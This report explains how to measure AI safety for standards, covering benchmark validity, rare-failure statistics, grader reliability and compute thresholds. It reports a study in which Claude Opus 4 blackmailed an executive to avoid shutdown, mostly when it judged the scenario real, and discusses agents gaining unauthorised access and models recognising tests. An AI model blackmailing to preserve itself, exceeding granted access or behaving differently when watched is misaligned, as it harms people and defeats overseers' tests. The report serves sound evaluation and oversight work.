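estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

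Yu and colleagues apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model. They take the refusal rates from a benchmark and the shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to chatbots.

| Kind of request | Refused in the test | Number per 10,000 real requests | Estimated number not refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 5 | 0.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 14 | 0.7 |
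| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 79 | 12 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 593 | 115 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are close, but the estimated frequencies differ almost tenfold. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, which is itself a question of external validity. Yu and colleagues add that frequency does not measure severity. One request about extremism, for example, could matter more than a hundred about sex. They also note that WildChat's users may not be typical.

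They also built their own benchmark, which tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In conversations about suicide attempts, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each gave inadequate answers in 12.5 per cent of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A standard has to specify whether it uses the failure rate, which describes the system, or the burden, which also depends on how popular the product is.

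Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which overlap with these. One that matters for AI agents is to find out what caused each failure. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a special format, so a low score may reflect trouble with the format. In a safety test, trouble with a tool can make a system look safer than it is. An agent that never breaks into the decoy computer may be well behaved, or it may not have worked out how to use the network tool.

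Their worked example is GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, but they want more justification for using it to draw conclusions about "logical reasoning". An AI company can likewise draw too broad a conclusion from a safety score, by reporting a low rate of harmful answers to a fixed list of prompts as evidence that its model is "safe".

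### When a test takes the place of a standard

In most industries, people agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check products against it. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI has reversed the order. Companies and researchers publish evaluations first, and policymakers then treat them as if they were agreed standards. (Abigail Jacobs is also one of the researchers behind the measurement procedure described above.)

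Abdu and Jacobs use "standard" in a narrow sense taken from NIST, the US standards institute. They mean an agreed way of doing something technical, which experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. The companies in the White House accord must adopt internal standards by 31 January, but these can be written sets of requirements that don't meet that definition.

They think several things go missing when an evaluation takes the place of a standard:

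- **Consensus and deliberation.** The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has voting rules, requires a balance of interests and has procedures for dealing with opposing views. Anyone can release an AI benchmark alone. Since there are many and nobody has agreed which to use, a company can choose the ones that suit it.
- **Knowledge of the subject.** A test of whether a model endangers children needs people who understand the dangers to children. Abdu and Jacobs object that AI companies gain a reputation for such expertise merely by having written the test.
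- **Protection against arbitrary choices.** American courts can review whether a government agency's decision was arbitrary. The designer of a benchmark doesn't have to justify its choices to anyone.

One example Abdu and Jacobs give is testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He said that testing was much less developed for AI than for aeroplanes and cars, and asked for funding for measurement research. They interpret this as a case for delaying regulation and leaving it to technical experts, many of whom work for AI companies. They may be right, but both benchmark reviews support what Amodei said about testing, which can be true even if it serves his company's interests.

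The essay relies mainly on public statements by companies and governments. These are good evidence of how they talk about evaluations, but weaker evidence of how much regulators defer to them. Abdu and Jacobs note that critics have long accused industry of having too much influence over standards bodies, and that since the 1980s small groups of companies have written standards faster by skipping wider consultation. They therefore doubt that making evaluations more like standards would help.

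They propose that policymakers ensure that standards come before evaluations and that somebody represents the public while both are being written. A strict order would be hard to keep, because trying to measure something often reveals that its definition is unworkable. But a committee can agree on a definition of unauthorised access before there is a good test for it, and publicly revise the definition later.

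### What measurement institutes could add

Most industrial countries have a national metrology institute, which maintains their measurement standards. Britain's is the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which officially launched its Centre for AI Measurement on 10 November 2026. According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the centre will work on methods for defining what a test measures, calculating uncertainty and producing reliable evidence of how AI systems perform in practice. It will also help companies try out new ways of checking AI systems, and share knowledge among the organisations that check them.

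The centre has a budget of £10.5 million before tax for four years from April 2026, according to the official contract notice on Find a Tender. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) specifies that the centre's research should focus on highly capable AI systems. The centre has had little time to choose its first problems. Crick explains that a call for evidence that closed on 9 October was meant to help it decide.

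NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* describes the strengths of these institutes, which, unlike AI companies, have no models to sell. They specialise in traceability, which means linking a measurement in a shop or factory back to a primary standard. They also state how uncertain a result is, supply reference data, and work with institutes abroad to make results comparable.

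Traceability is the hardest of these to transfer to AI. A thermometer maker can check its product against the freezing point of water, but there is no natural reference point for "harmful". An institute could provide a substitute, such as a set of agent logs containing known intrusions, on which every developer would test its monitor. The results would at least be comparable, although the institute would still need somebody's definition of an intrusion to make the set.

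NPL acknowledges that thorough work is slow and that metrology institutes have far less money and fewer staff than large technology companies. It also says that most institutes lack expertise in the social effects of AI and would need partners for that, and that ongoing checks on whether particular AI systems comply with a standard are probably outside their role. The institutes can therefore improve the tools, but other people will have to decide what counts as harm and whether a developer has passed.

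Government bodies that specialise in AI testing are working on the same problem. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU, finished its first guidance for outside evaluators in July. The guidance covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose a suitable benchmark and make results comparable. Singapore's institute has also published advice on testing whole AI systems, including their tools and surroundings, not just the models inside them.

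### Defining unauthorised access

The developer's safety team starts by collecting what people mean by "unauthorised access". Its security engineer thinks of getting past a lock. Its lawyer thinks of going beyond what the owner allowed, lock or no lock. After some argument, the team adopts this definition:

> An agent gains unauthorised access if, during a task, it reads data, changes data or runs a command on a system that the developer does not operate, and the system's owner has not permitted that action.

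The team adds decisions on the cases that caused the argument:

- A missing password is not permission, so the copied database counts. A web page that its owner published for anyone to read does not.
- A customer who supplies a stolen password cannot give permission on the owner's behalf, so using it counts. Whether the developer is to blame is a separate question.
- If a customer opens only its invoices to an agent, the agent's reading of the same customer's payroll counts.
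- A blocked attempt is not access, and the team records it separately.

The definition covers all three ways of getting in that the standard already addresses: unlisted addresses, misused passwords and misuse of permitted systems. The team then considers three proxies.

| Proxy | What it misses | What it may wrongly count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of staged tests in which an agent enters a decoy system | Ways in that the testers did not think of, and agents that behave differently on real tasks | Entries that happen only because the decoy was unrealistically easy to enter |
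| Connections to unlisted addresses that get past the gateway | Misused passwords and other misuse at listed addresses | Visits to harmless public pages that nobody had put on the list |
| Intrusions that reviewers find in a sample of real task records | Intrusions in tasks outside the sample, and actions that the records do not show | Access that the owner had permitted without the reviewers knowing |

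The gateway count has poor content validity on its own because it covers only one of the three ways in. The staged test can cover all three, but its external validity is doubtful. Reviewing real tasks avoids that problem, provided the reviewers can recognise an intrusion.

The team can test how well its reviewers detect intrusions by staging 60 of them on computers set up for the purpose, 20 for each way in, and mixing the records with the real ones. Suppose the reviewers find 19 of the connections to unlisted addresses, 15 of the misused passwords and 6 of the cases where an agent misused a system it was allowed to reach. If they find no real intrusions, that is fairly good evidence that the records they read contain no connections to unlisted addresses, but poor evidence that those records contain no misuse of permitted systems, because the reviewers missed 14 of the 20 staged cases.

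The developer can therefore report what the reviewers found for each way in and how many staged cases they caught, but it can't yet conclude that its agents do not gain unauthorised access. It still lacks a working proxy for misuse of permitted systems, so the standard continues to require a management process for it.

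## Working out how much a test can show

The developer's safety team now runs a staged test of 3,000 tasks. Each task gives an agent a chance to enter a decoy system without permission, and no agent does. Agents that break in once in every 10,000 tasks would still pass this test about three times out of four, and they would cause around 100 breaches in a month of a million tasks, so the result doesn't justify reporting a breach rate of zero.

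### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that an agent causes a breach in any one task. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the outcome of another, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. The team can therefore look for the value of p at which a clean run of this length would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

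(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 clean trials the bound is 0.1 per cent, so the agents could still cause up to 1,000 breaches a month. To show that they cause at most one a month, the team needs about 3 million clean trials, as many tasks as its customers assign in three months.

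The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run this long would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound.

A single breach raises the number of trials considerably:

| Breaches in the test | 95% upper bound on the rate | Trials needed to show at most one breach a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
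| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |

The team has to choose n before it starts. Otherwise it could stop whenever the figures look good, or exclude a run with a breach by calling it a rehearsal.

Independence is easy to lose. Suppose the team wrote only 30 different tasks and ran 100 variations of each, changing names and dates. If all the variations of a task always turn out the same way, the team has really run 30 trials, and the bound is about 10 per cent, or 100,000 breaches a month. Survey statisticians have a formula for cases in between:

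effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of variations per task, and r measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Even if r is 0.1, the 3,000 trials give only about as much information as 275 independent trials.

NIST's *New Report* (2026) introduces NIST AI 800-3, a publication on statistics for AI evaluation that separates two figures testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain, because a different selection of questions could have given a different result. When NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A safety standard nearly always needs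 generalised accuracy, because customers will give the model tasks that were not in the test.

NIST also recommends considering a type of statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. It can show whether scores vary mostly between questions or between repeated attempts at the same question. For example, a group of AI models averaged roughly 83 per cent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their scores on the table problems varied less between attempts at the same problem than their scores on the logic questions did, but more from one problem to another, so a tester would learn more from new table problems than from repeating old ones. The method needs extra assumptions. It is also more useful for common faults than for rare breaches, because a test without any failures provides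 no variation to analyse.

### Aircraft, cars and AI agents

In a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

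Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also tried a shortcut in which engineers remove bugs one at a time, record how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, started from the requirement that critical aircraft systems fail less than once in a billion hours. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion of the software could conclude from a clean run. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is:

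t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer therefore needs a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of a billion more. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours.

An observer can accept a shorter test only if they already have strong confidence from another source. Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's track record adds little. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last four models were all safe would have a five-in-six chance that the fifth is safe, and even that assumes the fifth resembles the others.

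The same question has come up in public about self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

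Self-driving cars will sometimes kill people, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars must drive to estimate their death rate to within 20 per cent. The estimate requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the cars kill people as often as human drivers do. For agents that cause one breach per million tasks, the same calculation gives 96 million tasks, or eight years of the developer's business.

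They also note that carmakers sometimes use a 50 per cent confidence level for components. At that level, the developer would need about 700,000 clean trials instead of 3 million. A standard that specifies a maximum rate but no confidence level therefore lets the developer choose a much easier test.

In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini agrees with the conclusion of the RAND estimate for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident. He also points out that the estimate assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. AI developers break that assumption whenever they change the model or its tools, and even a repair can break it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault, so engineers have to run the repaired software for a long time before they can trust it as much as before.

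Testers can run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once, which gives them an advantage over testers of cars and aircraft. If each trial costs one dollar, 3 million trials would cost $3 million, which a large developer can afford. For worse harms, this advantage is not enough. To show that an agent causes at most one disaster in ten years of this workload, the developer would need 360 million clean trials, which would cost $360 million at the same price. Trials this cheap also have to be simulated, and running more of them does not remove the errors that simulation introduces.

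### Test tasks that differ from real ones

Suppose 1 per cent of customers' tasks expose a password that the agents should not use, and the agents misuse it in one such task out of 20. Over a million tasks a month, that makes 500 breaches. If the staged tasks contain no exposed passwords, running 3 million of them will reveal none of these breaches. Littlewood and Strigini call the requirement statistical representativeness, meaning that test cases must occur in the same proportions as the inputs in real use.

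*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) collects recent measurements of how far tests of AI agents fall short. One team examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found flawed tasks in seven. On one of these benchmarks, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks. An idle agent would also get a perfect score in the developer's test, so the developer must report how much of the assigned work its agents completed.

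Many agent tests use a language model to play the customer. In another study that Caban cites, researchers compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers understated the agents' performance on difficult tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the score. The study did not measure safety, but a simulated customer who asks more questions and is more polite than a real one could also change how often an agent acts unsafely.

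### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when something in its instructions or surroundings suggests a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 control of email at a fictional company, where it read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. They also asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said the situation was a test.

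The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so the comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. The model is also old, and the scenario was extreme. Still, a gap that large would invalidate the developer's calculation. If the agents recognise nine out of ten staged tasks and behave well in those, only 300,000 of the 3 million clean trials show how they behave when they don't recognise a test. The bound then rises from one breach a month to ten, and the team can't calculate that without knowing which tasks the agents recognised.

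Searching the agents' written reasoning for remarks about a test catches only some of the cases where they recognise one. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the guidance that the international network of AI institutes completed in July, warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Measuring this unstated recognition is still a research problem. The guidance asks evaluators to report any stated recognition alongside the results and discuss how it affects those results.

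### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, by improving its instructions, tools and settings or giving it more time to reason. Testers who do this badly may conclude that a model lacks an ability that its users will soon find. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev and colleagues, 2024) reports solving 95 per cent of a set of hacking exercises with ordinary prompting, tools and repeated attempts. Earlier teams had reported 29 and 72 per cent on the same exercises. The teams used different models, which accounts for part of the gap, but a regulator who had read only the 29 per cent result would have badly underestimated what AI could do.

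Test results can also depend on who supplies the computing service. NAAIMES notes that two suppliers may run the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one compresses it to save money. It advises evaluators to compare their early results with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

Testers can also overdo elicitation by adjusting the instructions until they suit the test's questions. To prevent this, the network recommends dividing the tasks into separate sets. Evaluators try things out on two to five tasks, tune on 70 to 80 per cent, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. If the developer divided its 3,000 tasks this way, it would have at most 900 for the final test. Even if that test found no breaches, there could still be about 3,300 a month. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, so a team studying rare failures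 would do better to tune on a small set and save most of its tasks for the final test.

How much elicitation a test needs depends on its purpose. To learn how often agents break in during ordinary work, the team should use the settings customers use. To learn whether an agent could break in if told to, the team should try as hard as a determined attacker would.

### Graders who disagree or miss things

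Somebody, or some program, has to decide whether each trial contained a breach. With rare events, a high rate of agreement between graders can be misleading. Suppose two graders read 1,000 records and each reports ten breaches, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 990 records, or 99 per cent, mostly because nearly all the records are clean. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance:

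alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

This measure of agreement is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. For these two graders it is about 0.5. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.70 for scoring safety, and 0.80 where the safety score decides whether a company may release a system or has complied with a rule, though neither minimum is an accepted norm.

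Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. He chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share may not hold for the field as a whole. To check his work, he and three AI models classified all the papers separately. Their alpha was 0.83 on the factual question of whether a paper reported such a measure. When they judged the broader question of whether the measure suited the paper's design, the share of papers with a problem ranged from 61 to 84 per cent, depending on who judged. The developer should therefore instruct graders to record whether the agent opened the payroll folder, not whether it behaved appropriately.

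Graders can also agree and both be wrong. The developer's reviewers found only 6 of the 20 staged cases in which an agent misused a system it was allowed to reach. If graders catch a share d of the breaches and report none in a test, the upper bound on the breach rate is 3/(d × n). With d at 0.3 and 3,000 trials, up to about 3,300 breaches of this kind a month remain possible, rather than 1,000. The true figure could be higher, since 20 cases give only a rough estimate of d.

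An AI grader makes 3 million trials affordable, but if it wrongly reports a breach in one out of every 1,000 clean trials, people will have to check 3,000 false alarms. NAAIMES asks evaluators to compare an AI grader's decisions with human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders. When a fixed rule could grade a trial, for example by checking whether a decoy file was opened, evaluators should weigh using that rule against using an AI grader, whose answers vary.

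### What the institutes have agreed and left open

The network's members had already settled some principles by February 2026, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, include estimates of uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. The July guidance turns much of this into instructions. It asks evaluators to:

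- run several trials of each task and use a calculation of statistical power to choose how many tasks to include
- score every model's output by the same criteria, even where the instructions given to each model differ
- keep complete records of what the model and any AI grader did, with the exact version and settings
- read the records of failed and odd runs, looking for misunderstandings, refusals and cheating, such as searching for the answers online

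The guidance is narrower than its title suggests. It covers automated tests of what models can do, but not tests of agents or of what a model tends to do. The developer's test measures what an agent tends to do, so it is outside the guidance's scope on both counts. NAAIMES thinks many of the practices also suit agents, but refers readers elsewhere for the extra difficulties of testing them. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an auditor can use it to check how a team ran a test but not whether the result is good enough.

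Even within that scope, the members have not settled whether using a version of a test that needs less computing power counts as good practice, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. AISI reports that France's institute has since proposed starting from the decision the test will inform and running light tests before expensive ones. The network plans to work on agents next.

NIST is releasing its guidance in parts. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, that the network later built on. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft describes automated benchmarks as most suitable for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time. Few of the tasks customers give to agents are like that. On 24 November, NIST requested comments on another draft, announced in *Towards Best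 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

### What a test report must state

A standard can rely on a test only if the report lets a reader redo the arithmetic and judge the errors the arithmetic leaves out. But some details are dangerous to publish. According to AISI's summary, Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold material such as datasets on weapons or methods for getting round safeguards. A standard could require the developer to show such details to the auditor and publish the rest.

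The developer's report might contain these entries:

| The report must state | The developer's entry |
| --- | --- |
| What the test measured | Unauthorised access, by the team's published definition |
| The exact system | Model version, instructions, tools, safeguards, reasoning settings and computing supplier |
| The number of trials and of different tasks, and how the team chose them | 3,000 trials of 3,000 tasks, in the same proportions as last month's customer requests |
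| All breaches and discarded runs, with the upper bound and confidence level | No reported breaches and no discarded runs; at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, before correcting for missed breaches |
| Known differences from real use | Simulated customers, and decoy systems with little data in them |
| Signs that agents recognised the test | Remarks about a test in 240 trials |
| Elicitation, and whether the agents could do the work | Customers' usual settings; instructions tuned on separate tasks; 91% of the assigned work completed |
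| How well the graders did | Alpha of 0.74; 19 of 20 staged connections to unlisted addresses found, 15 of 20 misused passwords, and 6 of 20 misuses of permitted systems |

From these entries, an auditor can calculate limits of about 1,050 breaches a month through unlisted addresses, 1,330 through misused passwords and 3,300 through misuse of permitted systems. All three limits assume that the graders would do as well on the test as on the staged cases, and that the agents behave at work as they did in the test.

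## Deciding which AI systems the standard covers

A test report like the developer's takes weeks of work, and it would be unreasonable to demand one from every business with a chatbot. The standard therefore needs a coverage threshold, like the 25 km/h that kept golf carts out of the braking rule. Ideally the threshold would be a level of danger, but measuring danger is the slow work that the standard is meant to make companies do. Its writer has to select those companies by something that is easier to measure and tends to go with danger.

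### Compute, capability, users and revenue

| Candidate | When anyone can know it | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model | Before training starts, as an estimate | Capable models that were cheap to train |
| Tested capability | After training has begun, and after a lot of testing | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out |
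| Number of users | After release | Dangerous models with few users, including those a company uses only internally |
| Developer's revenue | Once a year, from the accounts | Well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell yet |

The number of users indicates how far a fault would spread, and revenue indicates which developers can afford an audit. Neither measures what a model can do, so lawmakers mostly use them alongside another criterion. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These duties include publishing a safety framework, a policy that sets out which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing is exempt from these heavier duties.

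Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a first filter has to use something easy to measure early in a model's life. That rules out capability tests and, before release, user numbers, though they accept that both could supplement training compute later.

### Counting training compute

For most language models, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

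training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training it on twice as much text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

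An outsider can check the number of operations against the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a customer used without seeing the model.

There is no standard method of counting compute, but Heim and Koessler think the details matter little while the compute used for the largest models grows fourfold a year. At that pace, a 20 per cent disagreement over the count equals about seven weeks of growth.

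A bigger dispute is over which training to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns that stage, that later fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent more compute, and that developers fine-tune too often to keep measuring it. The EU's AI Act and SB 53 count later training as well. That approach now fits better, because developers rely much more on later training than they used to.

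### Where the legal figures came from

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order does not explain the figure, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same figure in SB 53 that September.

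The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for the danger of large-scale harm, if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Negotiators settled on this figure in December 2023. The European Commission said at the time that the threshold captured the most advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

The EU set its compute threshold just below the level of the leading models, and the US set its threshold just above it. Neither based its threshold on a measurement of harm. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the risk at any given amount of compute is highly uncertain.

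The case for using compute anyway is mostly practical. More compute generally produces a more capable model, so a developer that cuts its compute to avoid the rules will usually get a weaker one. The developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a regulator can ask questions while there is still time to act on the answers. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this early identification of models as the main reason lawmakers chose compute. Large training runs are also expensive, so the rules don't cover small firms. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so only once or twice a year.

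### How a fixed figure drifts

Suppose a regulator set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations because models trained with that much compute had a worrying ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve three times in two years, so a developer could then match those models with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, an eighth of the threshold.

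That estimate is loose, since the plausible range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which puts the two-year saving between threefold and 28-fold. It is also based on how well models predict text, and dangerous skills may follow a different trend. Still, the Chinese company DeepSeek soon provided an example of such a saving. According to its technical report, released in December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's figure, yet DeepSeek reported performance comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

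At fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs become 16 times bigger in two years. Over that time, a regulator would have to raise a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ to keep covering only the leading models, but lower it to 1.25 × 10²⁴ to keep covering the same ability. These thresholds differ by a factor of 128, so unless a legislature says which goal it has, its successors can't update the number sensibly. SB 53 at least requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

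### Ability that the count leaves out

Developers can improve a model a great deal after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one trained with between 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵.

Some of the gain comes from computation done when a model is used, which measures of training compute leave out. A customer can let a model reason for longer, or run it a hundred times and keep the best answer. OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason at length before answering. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports figures from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which o1 and GPT-4o were equally good at predicting text after pre-training. On Anthropic's internal capability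 index, o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o scored 127.

Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way to keep a capable model under a compute threshold. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a recent AIME, an American mathematics exam. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47 per cent. The EU's count of training compute includes the generation of artificial training data, which would cover writing the examples. It is less clear whether it also includes training the model that wrote them. A bill passed by New York's legislature in June 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself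 if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes replacing compute with perplexity as a measure of what pre-training achieved. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts the next token. He expects new and unknown capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70. He suggests that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR researcher who considers this much better than compute alone, because a large part of recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

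But perplexity is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models have the same total error of 120 on a passage, but one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their average errors per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix that, but each company also tests its models on its own private code. Kaplan adds that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, and that this may be more dangerous.

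### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

The companies' own frameworks start from what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. The thresholds below, for help with chemical and biological weapons, come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework.

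| Company | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
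| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | The same actors without generative AI |

A model that can guide a chemistry graduate through making a known poison capable of killing ten people probably crosses OpenAI's line. That line includes no minimum death toll, although the framework as a whole concerns severe harms such as more than 50 deaths. The model does not cross Anthropic's line, because ten deaths are not a catastrophe under Anthropic's policy. Google's line depends on expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A model could cross it by slightly raising the chance of a huge attack, even if no particular amateur could succeed with its help.

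All three companies have changed their wording:

- Anthropic's version 2.2, from May 2025, also covered nuclear and radiological weapons and did not mention catastrophic damage. A separate threshold for more advanced weapons concerned help to state programmes. Since May 2026 it has asked whether a model can replace scarce world-class specialists.
- OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, placed a model at its "High" level if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat. Since April 2025 such help has counted only at the "Critical" level, and only if the threat is highly dangerous.
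- Google DeepMind's version 2, from February 2025, referred to a substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass-casualty event, where version 3.0 has expected harm.

Some of these changes narrow the threshold, while others may only describe the danger better. Outsiders can't tell how much difference a change makes unless the company assesses the same model under both the old and new wordings. A standard could require this whenever a threshold changes.

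The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if a careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace.

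### Deciding whether a model has crossed

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its fixed list of tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold. Both approaches put the burden of proof on the company to show that its model is harmless. That is sensible when weak testing makes a model look less capable than it is, but the company still judges its own argument.

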